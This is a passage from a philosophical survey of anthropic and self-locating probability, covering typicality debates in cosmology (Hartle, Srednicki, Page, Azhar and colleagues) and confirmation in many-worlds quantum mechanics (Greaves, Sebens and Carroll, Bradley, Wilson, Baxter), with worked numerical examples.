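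Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, agree that the original parable is absurd, but they attribute the absurdity to the assumption that we should be typical of almost any group. They rewrite the parable so that people don't know which group they belong to. On theory A, 100 million people lack a "jovian gene" and 100 billion carry it. On theory B, only the 100 million who lack it exist. The gene has no visible effects, and nobody has counted the population. You catch a disease, and your doctor, who believes theory A, gives you a drug that cures carriers but gives everyone else a painful rash. You get the rash. The probability of that was 1/1,001 on theory A and 1 on theory B, so the odds of theory B rise by a factor of 1,001. Azhar and colleagues see nothing strange in that conclusion.

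The last two replies are inconsistent. Under SIA, the patient would have favoured theory A by 1001:1 before taking the drug, and the rash would only have brought the odds back to 1:1. This is the same disagreement as in the case of the red and blue jackets, and Azhar and colleagues side with SSA.

### Was anybody selected?

The parable is meant to illustrate the selection fallacy, Hartle and Srednicki's term for calculating as though a physical process had picked us at random when we have no evidence that one did. The factor of 100 would be correct if someone had drawn one being from the whole solar system and found a human, but noticing that you are human involves no such draw. Hartle and Srednicki point out that they are both human, and that squaring the factor for that reason would clearly be wrong.

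In *Typicality Defended*, Page (2007) agrees that no selection took place but thinks we should calculate as if one had. He compares this with many-worlds quantum mechanics, in which every outcome of a measurement occurs. Physicists who hold that view still calculate as if one outcome had been selected, and use the results to test theories.

Azhar and colleagues imagine that scientists make five identical copies of a sleeping person, destroy the original and put the copies in identical rooms. Each copy has a creation number from 1 to 5, which records the order in which the scientists made them. A random device also assigns each copy a second number from 1 to 5. Everyone agrees that a copy should give each value of the random number a probability of 1/5. The same reasoning about the creation number seems to commit the selection fallacy, since no random process determined which copy is "me".

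The scientists then clone every copy again and repeat this a hundred times, telling the copies their numbers after each round. Each final copy remembers one series of a hundred creation numbers and one of a hundred random numbers. If the two series were labelled only X and Y, the copies could not work out which was which, even by pooling all their records. Azhar and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of number have no relevant difference.

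This is a strong reply to anyone who expects the two series to look different, but a weaker one to Adlam, whose objection is about what makes a probability correct. She could accept that the series look alike and still say that only the random device gives the copies an objective reason to assign a probability of 1/5.

Hartle and Srednicki also wrote that no observational data support the assumption that we are typical of some class of observers. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) replies that anyone can collect such data in a few minutes by comparing facts about themselves with the world's population. These data can show that you are a fairly typical human. Extending the result to observers on other worlds takes a further thought experiment, and Hartle and Srednicki dispute that extension.

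Garriga and Vilenkin argue instead for a version of the principle of mediocrity in which we should assume we are typical of any class we belong to until we have evidence that we aren't. They say physicists do this whenever they treat a measurement as a random sample from a bell curve. Without that assumption, the measurement would give no information about the quantity being measured. They think the ideal class consists of observers with exactly the same information, including details such as the name of the observer's dog.

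They also show that the right probability depends on who "we" are. Imagine a universe with equal numbers of large civilisations, with 900 citizens each, and small ones, with 100. Nobody knows the size of their own civilisation, but each civilisation has one astronomer who is about to find out. The astronomer should give "large" a probability of 1/2, because half of all astronomers live in large civilisations. An ordinary citizen should give it 9/10. If the astronomer chooses one citizen as a confidant, that citizen should lower the probability to 1/2, because a given citizen is nine times less likely to be chosen in a large civilisation than in a small one. Hartle and Srednicki define "we" as the whole scientific community, which makes us more like the astronomer. Individuals who ask about themselves can reasonably get a different answer.

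### Probabilities that add up to more than one

Page's main objection is that Hartle and Srednicki use only the evidence that red is observed somewhere, when we know something stronger, that we observe red. As an example, he imagines a theory in which one region of the universe certainly has an observer with data set 1, and 999 regions certainly have observers with data set 2. Each data set has probability 1 of existing somewhere, so the two probabilities add up to 2, even though no one observes both. If all the regions count equally, we have a 0.001 chance of observing data set 1 and a 0.999 chance of observing data set 2.

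Page requires that every theory's probabilities for the possible observations add up to one. The "some red" theory fails this test under Hartle and Srednicki's rule. With ten boxes and p = 1/2, the probability of an inhabited red box is 1/2 and the probability of an inhabited blue box is 511/512, which add up to about 1.5. Barlow noticed the same excess in the colour tests, and it is why CC can break the averaging condition.

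Page adds that the rule gives large universes an unfair advantage. Any theory with a big and varied enough multiverse makes our data almost certain to exist somewhere, so it gets a likelihood near one whatever we observe. He compares this to putting the theory on steroids. Typicality doesn't rule out theories on which we are unusual, but they need a high enough prior to make up for their low likelihood.

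Azhar and colleagues illustrate the point with a textbook problem. One urn holds two white balls and eight black ones, and another holds eight white and two black. Someone picks an urn at random and draws a white ball. The probability that it came from the first urn is now 1/5. But if we used only what we know for certain, that the chosen urn contains at least one white ball, the probability would stay at 1/2, because that is true of both urns. They say science would come to a halt if it could use only what is certain, because experimental results always carry some uncertainty.

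The comparison is a little unfair to Hartle and Srednicki. Their rule uses the probability that at least one white draw occurs. If only one person draws a ball, it gives the first urn a probability of 1/5, as the other rules do. But if ten people each draw from the chosen urn, putting the ball back every time, at least one white draw is very likely from either urn, and the rule gives the first urn a probability of about 0.47. The urn problem therefore shows what goes wrong with the rule in a large universe, which is where Hartle and Srednicki wanted to apply it.

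### Testing a theory together with a guess about who you are

Two years later, Srednicki and Hartle (2009) changed their position. In *Science in a Very Large Universe*, they accept that evidence about what exists somewhere can't distinguish between theories of a very large universe. They separate third-person probabilities, for what the universe contains, from first-person probabilities, for what we will observe. A physical theory supplies only third-person probabilities, because it doesn't specify which copy of our data is us.

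They fill the gap with a xerographic distribution, named after photocopying, which gives the probability that we are each particular copy. If there are n copies and we are typical, each probability is 1/n, but the probabilities can also be unequal. They then use observations to test a framework, which is a theory combined with a xerographic distribution. Each framework gets a prior and a likelihood, like any other hypothesis.

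They apply two distributions to the box model. If you are typical of all the observers, the likelihood of red is

(r ÷ N) × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]

where N is the number of boxes and r is the number of red ones. This is SSA's factor. If you are typical only of the observers who see red, the likelihood is 1 − (1 − p)ʳ, as in 2007. The earlier dispute between SSA and CC has thus become a choice between two xerographic distributions.

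Treating that choice as one more hypothesis gives a compromise. Take ten boxes with p = 1/2 again, and give the four combinations of theory and distribution equal priors:

| Framework | Likelihood of red | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| "All red", typical of all observers | 0.999 | 0.385 |
| "All red", typical of those who see red | 0.999 | 0.385 |
| "Some red", typical of all observers | 0.100 | 0.038 |
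| "Some red", typical of those who see red | 0.500 | 0.192 |

Adding up the rows gives odds of about 3.3:1 for "all red", between the 2:1 and the 10:1. The observation also raises the probability of the narrower distribution from 50% to about 58%. Srednicki and Hartle admit that this result follows trivially, since anyone who assumes she is one of the people who see red is bound to see red.

Srednicki and Hartle developed the method partly to deal with Boltzmann brains, which are brains that form out of random fluctuations. In some cosmological models, the universe lasts so long that Boltzmann brains with our exact memories vastly outnumber the ordinary people who have them. If we are typical, we are almost certainly Boltzmann brains, and we should expect our next observations to be chaotic. Srednicki and Hartle suggest an uneven distribution that gives weight only to copies of us near a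 big bang. This framework makes ordinary predictions, and if they come true, that supports the assumption that we are atypical.

They also assume that the priors for theories and for distributions are independent. *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology* (2017) calls this assumption crucial. The assumption is hard to reconcile with the Boltzmann case, in which the theory itself provides the reason for choosing an uneven distribution.

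Azhar and colleagues think this freedom would make empirical science nearly impossible. If a million people each toss a fair coin twenty times, there are better than even odds that someone gets twenty heads, but nobody defends a theory by assuming that she is that person. An uneven distribution would allow that kind of defense. If all ten boxes are inhabited and the one red observer gets 81 times as much weight as each blue one, the "some red" theory predicts red with probability 81/90, or 90%, so seeing red barely counts against it. They add that in a large enough universe, a suitable distribution could make a theory predict a background temperature of 5 degrees, nearly twice the real one.

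Srednicki and Hartle can answer that such distributions deserve low priors. That may be right, but the prior then replaces typicality as the reason to discount these distributions, and Srednicki and Hartle have given no general rule for setting it.

### Universes with at least one observer

*The Observer Strikes Back* (Hartle and Hertog, 2015) moves the colours into a single theory that allows two possible histories. The universe consists of N₁ red boxes with probability p₁, or N₂ blue boxes with probability p₂. Each box stands for a region about as large as the part of the universe we can see. The question is how likely we are to see red, given the theory.

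Hartle and Hertog multiply each history's chance by the probability that it contains at least one observer, then rescale so that the probabilities of red and blue add up to one, as Page demands. Further observers in the same history still make no difference. Hartle, Hawking and Hertog (2010) explain why in *The No-Boundary Measure in the Regime of Eternal Inflation*. If a universe contains n copies of us and each has a 1/n chance of being us, the n chances add up to 1, whatever n is.

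To see how the rule behaves, suppose the red history has a million boxes and a chance of 1/10, and the blue history has ten boxes and a chance of 9/10.

| Chance that a box is inhabited | Probability of seeing red, Hartle and Hertog | Probability if every observer counts |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| One in 10,000 | 0.991 | 0.9999 |
| 1/2 | 0.100 | 0.9999 |

If observers are rare in both histories, each history is weighted in proportion to its size, because a larger universe has more places where we might occur. Cosmologists call this volume weighting, and Hartle and Hertog stress that here it follows from the theory without an extra assumption. If observers are common in both, the histories keep their original probabilities, whatever their sizes.

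They use the rule on a model of the early universe in which the most likely histories have very little inflation. Physicists measure inflation in e-folds, each of which multiplies the volume of space by about 20, and our observations require about 60 of them. If observers are rare, volume weighting multiplies the chance of a history by about 20 for every extra e-fold, which makes us reasonably likely to see a universe that inflated a great deal. The most likely history can therefore differ from the one we are most likely to observe.

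Nobody can calculate the chance that observers evolve in a given region, but Hartle and Hertog note that it cancels out when observers are rare in both histories or common in both. The cancellation is convenient, but it doesn't show that observers beyond the first in a history should carry no weight.

### The Principle of Self-Locating Indifference

Azhar and colleagues count all of them. In *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016), Azhar had concluded that the principle of mediocrity was more questionable than people generally claimed. In the 2026 paper, he and his colleagues defend a narrow form of it, the Principle of Self-Locating Indifference.

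The principle applies to an observer at one instant. Her subjective state is everything she believes at that instant about herself and her surroundings, true or false. Imagine using a theory to generate an enormous list of complete universes, on which each possible universe appears as often as its probability requires. The observer should make predictions as if someone had picked her at random from everybody on the list who shares her subjective state. The probability that some claim X is true of her is then

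Σ P(U) × k(U) ÷ Σ P(U) × n(U)

Here P(U) is the theory's probability for universe U, n(U) is the number of observers in U who share her state, and k(U) is the number of those for whom X is true. The sums run over all universes the theory allows.

In their example, a theory allows two universes. The first has probability 1/3 and contains one observer in your state, who will have a heart attack within a day. The second has probability 2/3 and contains two observers in your state, one of whom will have a heart attack within a day. The formula's numerator is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1 = 1 and its denominator is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3, so your risk is 3/5. Under Hartle and Hertog's rule, the universes keep their probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, and your risk is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

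The formula has the same form as Thomas's Proportionality, and one argument for it resembles his. Azhar and colleagues number the observers in each universe, ask what you should believe after learning your number, and work back to what you should believe before learning it. They compare this to the thirder's reasoning about Sleeping Beauty. They also argue that following the principle maximises the expected share of observers who draw correct conclusions.

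### One theory or two?

Azhar and colleagues say the principle does not commit them to SIA, despite the resemblance so far, because they count observers only within a theory. They compare two theories by calculating the first-person probability of the new observation under each and applying Bayes's theorem as usual, so having more observers does not in itself make a theory more probable.

Azhar and colleagues do not discuss the even split, but their formula applies to it. Suppose first that the coin theory and the many-observer theory are rival accounts of how the world works, and that someone considers them equally probable before she opens her eyes. Under the coin theory, the expected number of observers who see red is 1/2 and the expected total is 1, so red has probability 1/2. Under the many-observer theory, five of ten observers see red, so red again has probability 1/2. Because red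 is equally probable under both theories, the many-observer theory has a posterior of 1/2.

Now suppose there is only one theory, which says that an earlier fair coin flip decided whether the universe would follow the one-observer plan or the ten-observer plan. The two plans are now outcomes of the same theory, so the formula weights each by its number of observers. Averaged over the universes on the list, the ten-observer plan contributes 1/2 × 5 = 5/2 people who see red per universe, and the one-observer plan contributes 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The odds are 10:1 in favor of the ten-observer plan, which gives it a probability of 10/11.

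| How the two plans are related | Before you look | After you see red | Matching rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival theories | 1/2 | 1/2 | SSA |
| Outcomes of one chancy theory | 10/11 | 10/11 | SIA |

In the other colour variants too, the principle gives SSA's answers if the plans are rival theories and SIA's if they are outcomes.

Azhar and colleagues give several reasons for the separation. When we ask what a theory predicts, we assume it is true, so we can use its own probabilities to decide how often each universe should appear on the list. No such probabilities connect one theory with another. Comparing theories before any new evidence requires choosing priors, and Azhar and colleagues think no firm rules exist for that. They also want to avoid the presumptuous philosopher problem, in which anyone could make a hypothesis probable by adding a huge number of observers to it.

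The first reason is the best of these because it puts the boundary where Thomas's argument, which needs known chances, also stops applying directly. The last reason is less secure. If a chance event in the early universe had decided between a trillion trillion observers and a trillion trillion trillion, the principle would favour the larger number by a trillion to one, and a philosopher could conclude this without any astronomical observations.

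The boundary can also be hard to find. Suppose you don't know whether a coin chose between the two plans or whether one of them is a law of nature. You give the coin a probability of 1/2 and each law 1/4. Under the principle, the ten-observer plan then has a probability of 1/4 + 1/2 × 10/11, or about 70%, both before and after you see red. Learning about the plan's origin could move that figure towards 1/2 or 10/11, even if what you learned never made one plan more likely than the other by ordinary standards. Cosmologists could face the same difficulty in deciding whether universes with different constants are outcomes of one theory or belong to separate theories.

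The rule differs from SSA when a theory might produce nobody. In the variant where anyone who would have seen green does not exist, everyone on either list sees red. Seeing red is then certain under both theories, so each stays at 1/2, whereas SSA gives the many-observer theory 2/3. SSA favors that theory because it includes the probability that someone exists, a term that also appears in Srednicki and Hartle's formula. Azhar and colleagues object to this term because it assigns a first-person probability to our not existing, which nobody could ever observe.

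If a single universe and a multiverse are rival theories, the existence of life gives the multiverse no support, however rare life is. This is less support than the minimum that Isaacs and colleagues proved, so the rule must break one of their conditions. It breaks the one on evidential posteriors, because the factor for a world depends on which theory the world belongs to. Azhar and colleagues leave fine-tuning to future work, but they could still let the existence of life count by building it into the priors.

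They face a similar question about anything an observer has always known, since the principle is a method for learning from new observations. They suggest imagining the time before anyone had discovered the old evidence and asking what priors would have been reasonable then. That works fairly well for the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers had measured long before Einstein explained it. It is less clear what this means for a fact that every observer has always known, such as her own existence.

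### Unequal weights within one world

Boltzmann brains are a problem for any rule that counts all observers in the same state equally. Azhar and colleagues accept that, if such brains dominate, you are almost certainly one of them. They admit that this is logically possible, but they reject theories in which these brains dominate because a Boltzmann brain has no grounds to trust its memories or reasoning. If such a theory were true, nobody in your position could do science.

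*Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, a draft paper by Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, examines the option of giving up equal weights. The usual assumption, which they call Center Indifference, gives every centre in a world the same prior probability. If good science pointed to a world full of deluded duplicates, someone who held this assumption would have to reject the science or conclude that she was probably deluded herself. Oddly, if engineers were about to learn how to put brains in vats and feed them illusions, someone who held Center Indifference and was determined to believe she was not deceived would have to expect the project to fail or humanity to end first.

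The rival view, Center Bias, gives a deceived centre less prior probability than an undeceived one in the same world. With a discount factor of 0.1, for example, each deceived centre gets a tenth of the weight of an undeceived one. You could believe in a world with many deceived duplicates and still think you were probably not among them. Dogramaci and colleagues note that Srednicki and Hartle roughly anticipated this view with their xerographic distributions.

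One attraction is that many replies to scepticism justify trust only in oneself. For example, some philosophers say you are entitled to assume you are not deceived because you could not inquire into anything otherwise. That gives you no reason to think other people are not deceived. Under Center Indifference you would need such a reason, because you can't be confident about yourself without being confident about most people with ordinary evidence.

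A simple coin-toss case shows the drawback. On Monday, one person is in a green room and sees its colour correctly. She dies that night, and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, another person wakes on Tuesday in a green room. If it lands heads, another person wakes on Tuesday in a white room under green light and mistakes the room for green. Nobody else ever exists.

On Monday, the coin has not yet been tossed, so heads and tails should be equally probable given that it is Monday. Each Monday centre therefore gets the same probability, x. The Tuesday centre in the tails world is undeceived and also gets x, while the deceived Tuesday centre in the heads world gets 0.1x with a discount factor of 0.1. The total is 1.1x for the heads world and 2x for the tails world, so heads has a prior probability of 1.1 ÷ 3.1, or about 35%. The coin is fair, but the prior for heads is below 50%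 before anyone has any evidence, just because heads leads to a deceived person.

If each world instead gets a probability of 1/2, then 10/11 of the heads world's share must fall on Monday, but only half of the tails world's share does. Given that it is Monday, the probability of heads is then about 65%, even though the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet. Dogramaci and colleagues call this kind of result especially catastrophic if the rooms are a different colour on each day, because a person could then know that it is Monday.

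The structure is the same as in Sleeping Beauty, and the coin case becomes Sleeping Beauty if the discount factor falls to zero, which removes the deceived person. Dogramaci and colleagues find that Center Bias also conflicts with reflection, the principle that your present belief should match what you expect to believe later. They think these problems are in some ways more pressing for Center Bias than the corresponding ones in Sleeping Beauty.

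## What happens when the many-observer theory is many-worlds quantum mechanics?

Quantum mechanics supplies a many-observer theory in which the extra observers are all successors of one person. Quantum mechanics assigns a number called an amplitude to each possible result of a measurement, and the Born rule says that squaring the amplitude's size gives the probability of that result. On a one-world theory, these probabilities are chances, so a physicist who measures whether a particle's spin is up or down gets one result at random. In 1957 Hugh Everett proposed what is now usually called the many-worlds theory, which has no random step. Every possible result occurs on its own branch of reality, where a successor of the physicist sees it, and the squared amplitudes are the weights of the branches.

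The one-world theory corresponds to the coin theory, and the many-worlds theory to the many-observer theory. Which result you see is then self-locating evidence. *A Heptalemma for Quantum Mechanics* (2025) treats all the branches as parts of one unusually rich world, so that you saw "up" is a fact about where you are in it. *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026) claims more broadly that, if quantum mechanics is right, almost all our beliefs, except those about fundamental physics, are probably about our location among the branches.

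### Quantum Wombat and ten tosses

*Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty* (Wilson 2014) gives the smallest case. Someone called Wombat has measured a spin but has not yet looked at the result. On the one-world theory, there is one Wombat, who has an even chance of seeing Up or Down. On the many-worlds theory, there are two Wombats on branches of equal weight, and one will see Up and the other Down. Wombat looks and sees Up.

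This case is the even split with two observers instead of ten. The one-world theory has a factor of 1/2 under all three rules. The many-worlds theory has a factor of 1 under CC and SIA, since exactly one Wombat sees Up, and 1/2 under SSA. Seeing Up therefore favours many worlds by 2:1 under CC and SIA and is neutral under SSA, and seeing Down would have had the same effect.

Now let an experimenter toss a quantum coin ten times, using a fresh spin measurement for each toss. On the one-world theory, the exact sequence she sees had a chance of 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024. On the many-worlds theory, there are 1,024 observers, one for each sequence. If the theories start out equally probable, the odds for many worlds are:

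| Moment | CC | SIA | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first toss | 1:1 | 1:1 | 1:1 |
| After ten tosses, before she looks | 1:1 | 1,024:1 | 1:1 |
| After she looks | 1,024:1 | 1,024:1 | 1:1 |

CC and SIA end up at the same odds for different reasons. Under SIA, the existence of the copies changes the odds, and looking adds nothing because her sequence is equally improbable on both theories. Under CC, the odds change only when she looks, because what she sees rules out 1,023 of the 1,024 one-world possibilities but doesn't count against the many-worlds theory. If she looked after every toss, CC's odds would double each time she looked, and SIA's would double each time the world branched.

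SSA's neutrality depends on the reference class. If the class also includes 1,024 people who died before the experiment, her sequence belongs to one person in 2,048 on the many-worlds theory. On the one-world theory, the sequence has a 1/1,024 chance of occurring, and if it occurs, it belongs to one person in 1,025. The odds become about 512:1 in favor of many worlds. Including people who are alive during the experiment doesn't have this effect, because they branch along with her.

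### Evidence from watching the weather

Most writers on the subject think the 1,024:1 ratio is a sign of a mistake. The two theories are supposed to make the same predictions, so an experiment should not favour one of them, especially when every possible result would have favoured it equally. Bradley calls this outcome Naïve Confirmation and points out that it doesn't require a laboratory. Whether it rains today depends partly on quantum events, so rain was certain on some branch if there are many worlds, but less than certain if there is only one. Ancient people who thought of the many-worlds theory could therefore have found overwhelming evidence for it just by observing the weather.

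Giving the theory a low prior does not help much. Twenty tosses turn odds of a million to one against it into roughly even odds. Wilson notes that branches can separate in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, so the prior would have to be well below 10⁻²⁰ for the theory to remain improbable. That amounts to ruling the theory out before looking at any evidence. The problem also affects people who don't believe in many worlds but think the theory might be true.

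CC has a second fault, which appears when both rival theories involve branching. Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, describe a particle that is in one of two states with equal prior probability. The Up branch will have weight 9/10 if the particle is in the first state and 1/10 if it is in the second. Alice measures the particle and sees Up. A physicist would now favour the first state by 9:1, but somebody sees Up in either case, so CC leaves the odds at 1:1. Under CC, experiments would therefore strongly support many worlds but provide almost no evidence about which quantum state the worlds are in.

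Bradley observes that SIA has its own version of the problem, since it would make you strongly favour many worlds just because you exist. That makes the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment a real case. Learning your branch doesn't cancel this preference, because your result is equally improbable on both theories. In the doomsday argument, by contrast, learning your birth rank does cancel SIA's preference for a large population.

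SIA supports Everett's theory because of the number of observers it implies, not because of any other merit. SIA would give even more support to a less plausible theory on which each measurement makes a thousand copies of the experimenter for every result. After ten measurements, it would favour that theory over ordinary many-worlds by 10³⁰ to 1.

### Letting branch weights act as chances

The most common response is to use branch weights the way a one-world theory uses chances. In the ten tosses, each branch has weight 1/1,024. If this is the likelihood of your sequence on the many-worlds theory, it equals the one-world chance, and the odds stay at 1:1. Weighting also removes SSA's problem with the dead, because the 1,024 copies together count as one person.

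The tosses are a special case, since counting branches equally would give the same likelihood. If each of ten measurements instead has a 90% chance of Up, quantum mechanics gives exactly nine Ups a probability of about 39%. Only 10 of the 1,024 possible sequences contain exactly nine Ups, so counting branches equally would give about 1%. Experiments agree with the 39% figure, so an Everettian needs the weights. She still has to justify using them as probabilities when every branch is equally real.

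Greaves, in *On the Everettian epistemic problem*, separates the practical question of how to act if all the results will happen from the question of how results can be evidence for the theory. For example, if you must choose between a disaster on the Up branch and one on the Down branch, a disaster will happen somewhere either way. David Deutsch and David Wallace argue that a rational person will still prefer the disaster to fall on the branch with less weight. She cares about her successors in proportion to their branch weights, a pattern of concern that Greaves calls a caring measure. Greaves takes this answer to the practical question for granted and argues that an answer to the second question follows from it.

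Greaves calls her rule Extended Conditionalization. Before the measurement, you divide your credence in each theory among the possible results, using chances for a one-world theory and weights for a branching one. When you see a result, you discard the credence you gave to the others and rescale what remains. In the ten-toss case, each theory starts with credence 1/2, so each sequence gets 1/2 × 1/1,024 on either theory, and seeing any sequence leaves the odds unchanged. In Alice's case, Up gets 1/2 × 9/10 on one hypothesis and 1/2 × 1/10 on the other, so seeing Up gives odds of 9:1, which CC did not give. Greaves calls the rival policy, which gives CC's answers here, Naive Conditionalization. It supports many worlds whatever the evidence, and she treats this as a reductio of the policy.

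On her account, every result of the measurement happens, so the branches are not alternative possibilities. An experimenter who knows the theory and the quantum state therefore has nothing to be uncertain about before the measurement, but should still bet and learn as if the branches were alternatives with those chances.

Greaves credits the philosopher Tim Maudlin with an objection. Even if somebody yesterday would have cared more about the heavier branches, why should that affect what I believe today about which branch I am on? If the measurement was made before I was born, no earlier version of me existed to care about anything. Greaves answers that after the branching I really am uncertain where I am, so a credence makes sense without any predecessor. She adds that believers in a one-world theory match their credences to chances without a further argument, and she thinks it would be a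 double standard to demand one from Everettians for matching credences to branch weights. This treats the two theories equally, but it makes the link between weight and belief a basic principle.

Greaves and Myrvold (2008), in *Everett and evidence*, develop an account of confirmation that does not assume any branching theory is true. They insist on this because the evidence for quantum mechanics is itself in question. They conclude that statistics can support a branching theory in the same way as they support a theory of chances. Dawid and Thebault (2014) describe the weights in this approach as primitive and non-probabilistic. They also argue that Deutsch and Wallace's programme is not empirically viable as it stands.

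### The moment before you look

Sebens and Carroll try to derive the weights from a principle about belief. They consider the time after the world has branched but before the experimenter has seen the result. She then has ordinary self-locating uncertainty, like someone in a black room who wonders which world the room is in. Tappenden (2009), in *Evidence and Uncertainty in Everett's Multiverse*, also holds that confirmation in a branching universe requires the possibility of such uncertainty.

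Their principle is that a change made purely to the surroundings of a system should not affect your probabilities for results within it. Suppose two detectors record one spin measurement with equal amplitudes. The first shows a heart or a diamond, and the second a club or a spade. On one branch the detectors show heart and club, and on the other, diamond and spade. Now imagine the second detector wired the other way round, so that the branches are heart and spade, and diamond and club. The argument has three steps:

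1. Rewiring the second detector does not affect the first, so heart has the same probability under both wirings.
2. Under the new wiring, heart and spade are on the same branch, so they have the same probability.
3. The first detector is only part of the second one's surroundings, so spade also has the same probability under both wirings.

Under the original wiring, heart and spade must therefore be equally probable. Each is on a different branch, so the two branches are equally probable too. Sebens and Carroll extend the argument to unequal amplitudes and derive the Born rule.

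Counting branches conflicts with this principle. In another of their examples, Alice's device measures a particle, and if the result is Up, Bob's device measures a second particle. Alice has seen neither result. Before Bob's measurement there are two branches, one of them Up. Afterwards there are three, two of them Up. If she counted branches, her probability for Up would rise from 1/2 to 2/3 because Bob's device measured a different particle. If she uses branch weights instead, Bob's measurement splits the Up branch into two branches of weight 1/4 each, and her probability for Up stays at 1/2.

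When a branch contains several copies of an observer, Sebens and Carroll give each copy the branch's full weight. Suppose Sleeping Beauty wakes on two indistinguishable days if a fair quantum measurement gives Up, and on one if it gives Down. Each branch has weight 1/2, so the three wakings are equally probable and Up has probability 2/3. Sebens and Carroll thus treat branches as containing extra observers, but weight each observer by her branch. Copying someone within a branch adds to the total weight, whereas branching only divides it. Their formula has the same form as the one Azhar and colleagues use, with branch weights in place of the probabilities of universes. It gives probabilities within a theory. Sebens and Carroll then compare theories by how probable each makes the data, so ten tosses of a fair quantum coin don't favour either theory.

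### Drawing a branch from an urn

In *Confirmation in a Branching World*, Bradley compares learning which branch you are on to drawing a sample from a population. His later paper applies the urn analogy from his fine-tuning argument. Seeing Up is like drawing a small ball through a hole that lets both small and large balls through, which is no evidence of how many balls the urn holds. Treating the evidence as "there is an Up branch" would be like assuming that only small balls fit through the hole, so that you are sure to observe an Up branch if there is one. But if many worlds is true, an Up branch can exist while you are on the other one. Bradley therefore takes the full evidence to be "I learned that Up occurs on this branch by a random procedure", which is equally probable on both theories.

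This is SSA's reasoning, and it treats branches as places with extra observers, any of whom you might have been. Bradley acknowledges that being selected from among the branches is only a metaphor, since no physical process does the selecting. If Up has a 70% chance on the one-world theory, he assigns 70% to being on the Up branch of the many-worlds theory, and the odds between the two theories again stay the same. He leaves open what justifies using branch weights as probabilities in this way and calls it a central problem for Everettians.

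Wilson finds a gap in Bradley's original argument about branches of equal weight. You see only one result, so the procedure can't be certain to select both, but it might still select Up 99% of the time rather than half. A principle of indifference between subjectively identical observers would justify the even split, but it would also give equal probabilities to branches of unequal weight, contradicting the Born rule. Wilson relies instead on symmetry. When the weights are equal, nothing in the physical situation favours either branch, so any uneven division would be arbitrary.

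### Must a thirder believe in many worlds?

Wilson and Bradley agree that Wombat's result favours neither theory, but disagree about Sleeping Beauty. When Titelbaum's Beauty sees a coloured paper, her case looks just like Wombat's, with tails in place of many worlds and the two days in place of the two branches. Bradley argues that if seeing the red paper makes tails more probable for her, then seeing Up should make many worlds more probable for Wombat. He concludes that thirders must accept that many worlds is easily confirmed.

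Wilson accepts the thirder's answer but denies that it carries over to many-worlds quantum mechanics. In his view, Beauty doesn't need the paper to reach 1/3, because she should already give heads that credence before she sees it. On Sunday she knew that she had no evidence from after the toss, so she matched her credence to the coin's chance. When she wakes, it might be Tuesday, in which case she is awake only because the coin landed tails. She can no longer be sure that she has no evidence from after the toss, so she can't rely on the chance. If she learns that it is Monday, she can be sure again and returns to 1/2.

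Wombat has no such assurance to lose, because no coin decides whether quantum mechanics involves one world or many. He knows that one of the two theories was true all along, so becoming unsure which branch he is in should not change his credence in either.

To show that chance makes the difference, Wilson invents God's Gambling Game. At each measurement, God tosses a coin to choose a result and creates a branch where it occurs. He then tosses another coin, and on tails he also creates a branch with the other result. Someone who knows the world works this way should reason like a thirder and, after the measurement, give a probability of 2/3 to there being two branches. But this reasoning doesn't support the theory that the world works this way. Wilson suggests that thirder reasoning also doesn't apply if Beauty's number of wakings depends on whether a mathematical theorem is true, and he leans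 towards 1/2 because no chance process is involved.

Wilson's argument does not require branches to be extra observers who split off from one person. On a "diverging" version of the many-worlds theory, branches are parallel worlds that match up to the measurement but share no parts. Wombat was then on a single branch all along but did not know which. Before he looks, the branches are alternatives for him, like the possible futures in a one-world theory. On the "overlapping" version, he starts on a trunk shared by all the branches, and only after the measurement is he uncertain which branch he is on. Wilson thinks the choice between these versions should not affect what past results support. It would if the analogy with Beauty held, and he counts that against the analogy.

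The argument shows that one way of reaching the thirder's answer does not also lead to many worlds, but it does not help someone who reaches that answer through SIA, which counts observers whether a coin, a law or nothing at all determined their number. Like Azhar and colleagues, Wilson's thirder applies SIA to the outcomes of a chance process and SSA to rival theories, and has the same difficulty separating the two kinds of question. Bradley's (2015) reply to Wilson, *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty*, rejects both the defence of the thirder and the claim that the analogy fails.

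### Does life favour many histories?

In *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?*, Baxter (2026) accepts that branch weights govern ordinary experiments but argues that the existence of life can still support many worlds. A history here is a complete course of events, from the formation of stars to the evolution of organisms. If histories with life are extremely rare, it is surprising for a single actual history to contain life, but if many histories are actual, some can be expected to contain it. If the chance of life in a single history were one in a million, and life on some branch were nearly certain, the existence of life would shift the odds towards many worlds by a factor of about a million.

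The evidence here is only that some history contains life, including someone who can ask the question. Baxter does not use the details of our own history, because every exact history is improbable, like every exact order of a shuffled pack. Life is supposed to be more like a royal flush, which stands out from other hands. He also has to reject the view that we should take our existence for granted before comparing theories.

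The conclusion depends on life being rare, and nobody knows whether it is. A single universe may contain so many planets that life was likely to arise somewhere. Baxter replies that we have seen no clear sign of life elsewhere, though he grants that this is better evidence about detectable civilisations than about microbes. If the expected number of independent origins of life in a history is a small number λ, the probability that a history with life has a second origin is only about λ/2. If life is rare, we should therefore expect to appear alone whether there is one history or many, so our apparent solitude does not favour either.

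The rare outcome must also be one that can vary between branches. Ordinary branches share the same laws, so they provide many attempts at the chemistry of life but not many sets of physical constants. Any other theory with enough attempts, such as one with infinite space, would gain the same support.

The most serious difficulty is branch weight. If life has a one-in-a-million chance in one history, branches with life may have a total weight of one in a million, and treating weights as chances would leave the odds between the two theories at 1:1. Baxter answers that weight determines what a typical observer should expect to see, but he is asking why any observer's situation exists at all. He argues that a branch with life is actual however small its weight, and concludes that weight limits the argument but does not defeat it.

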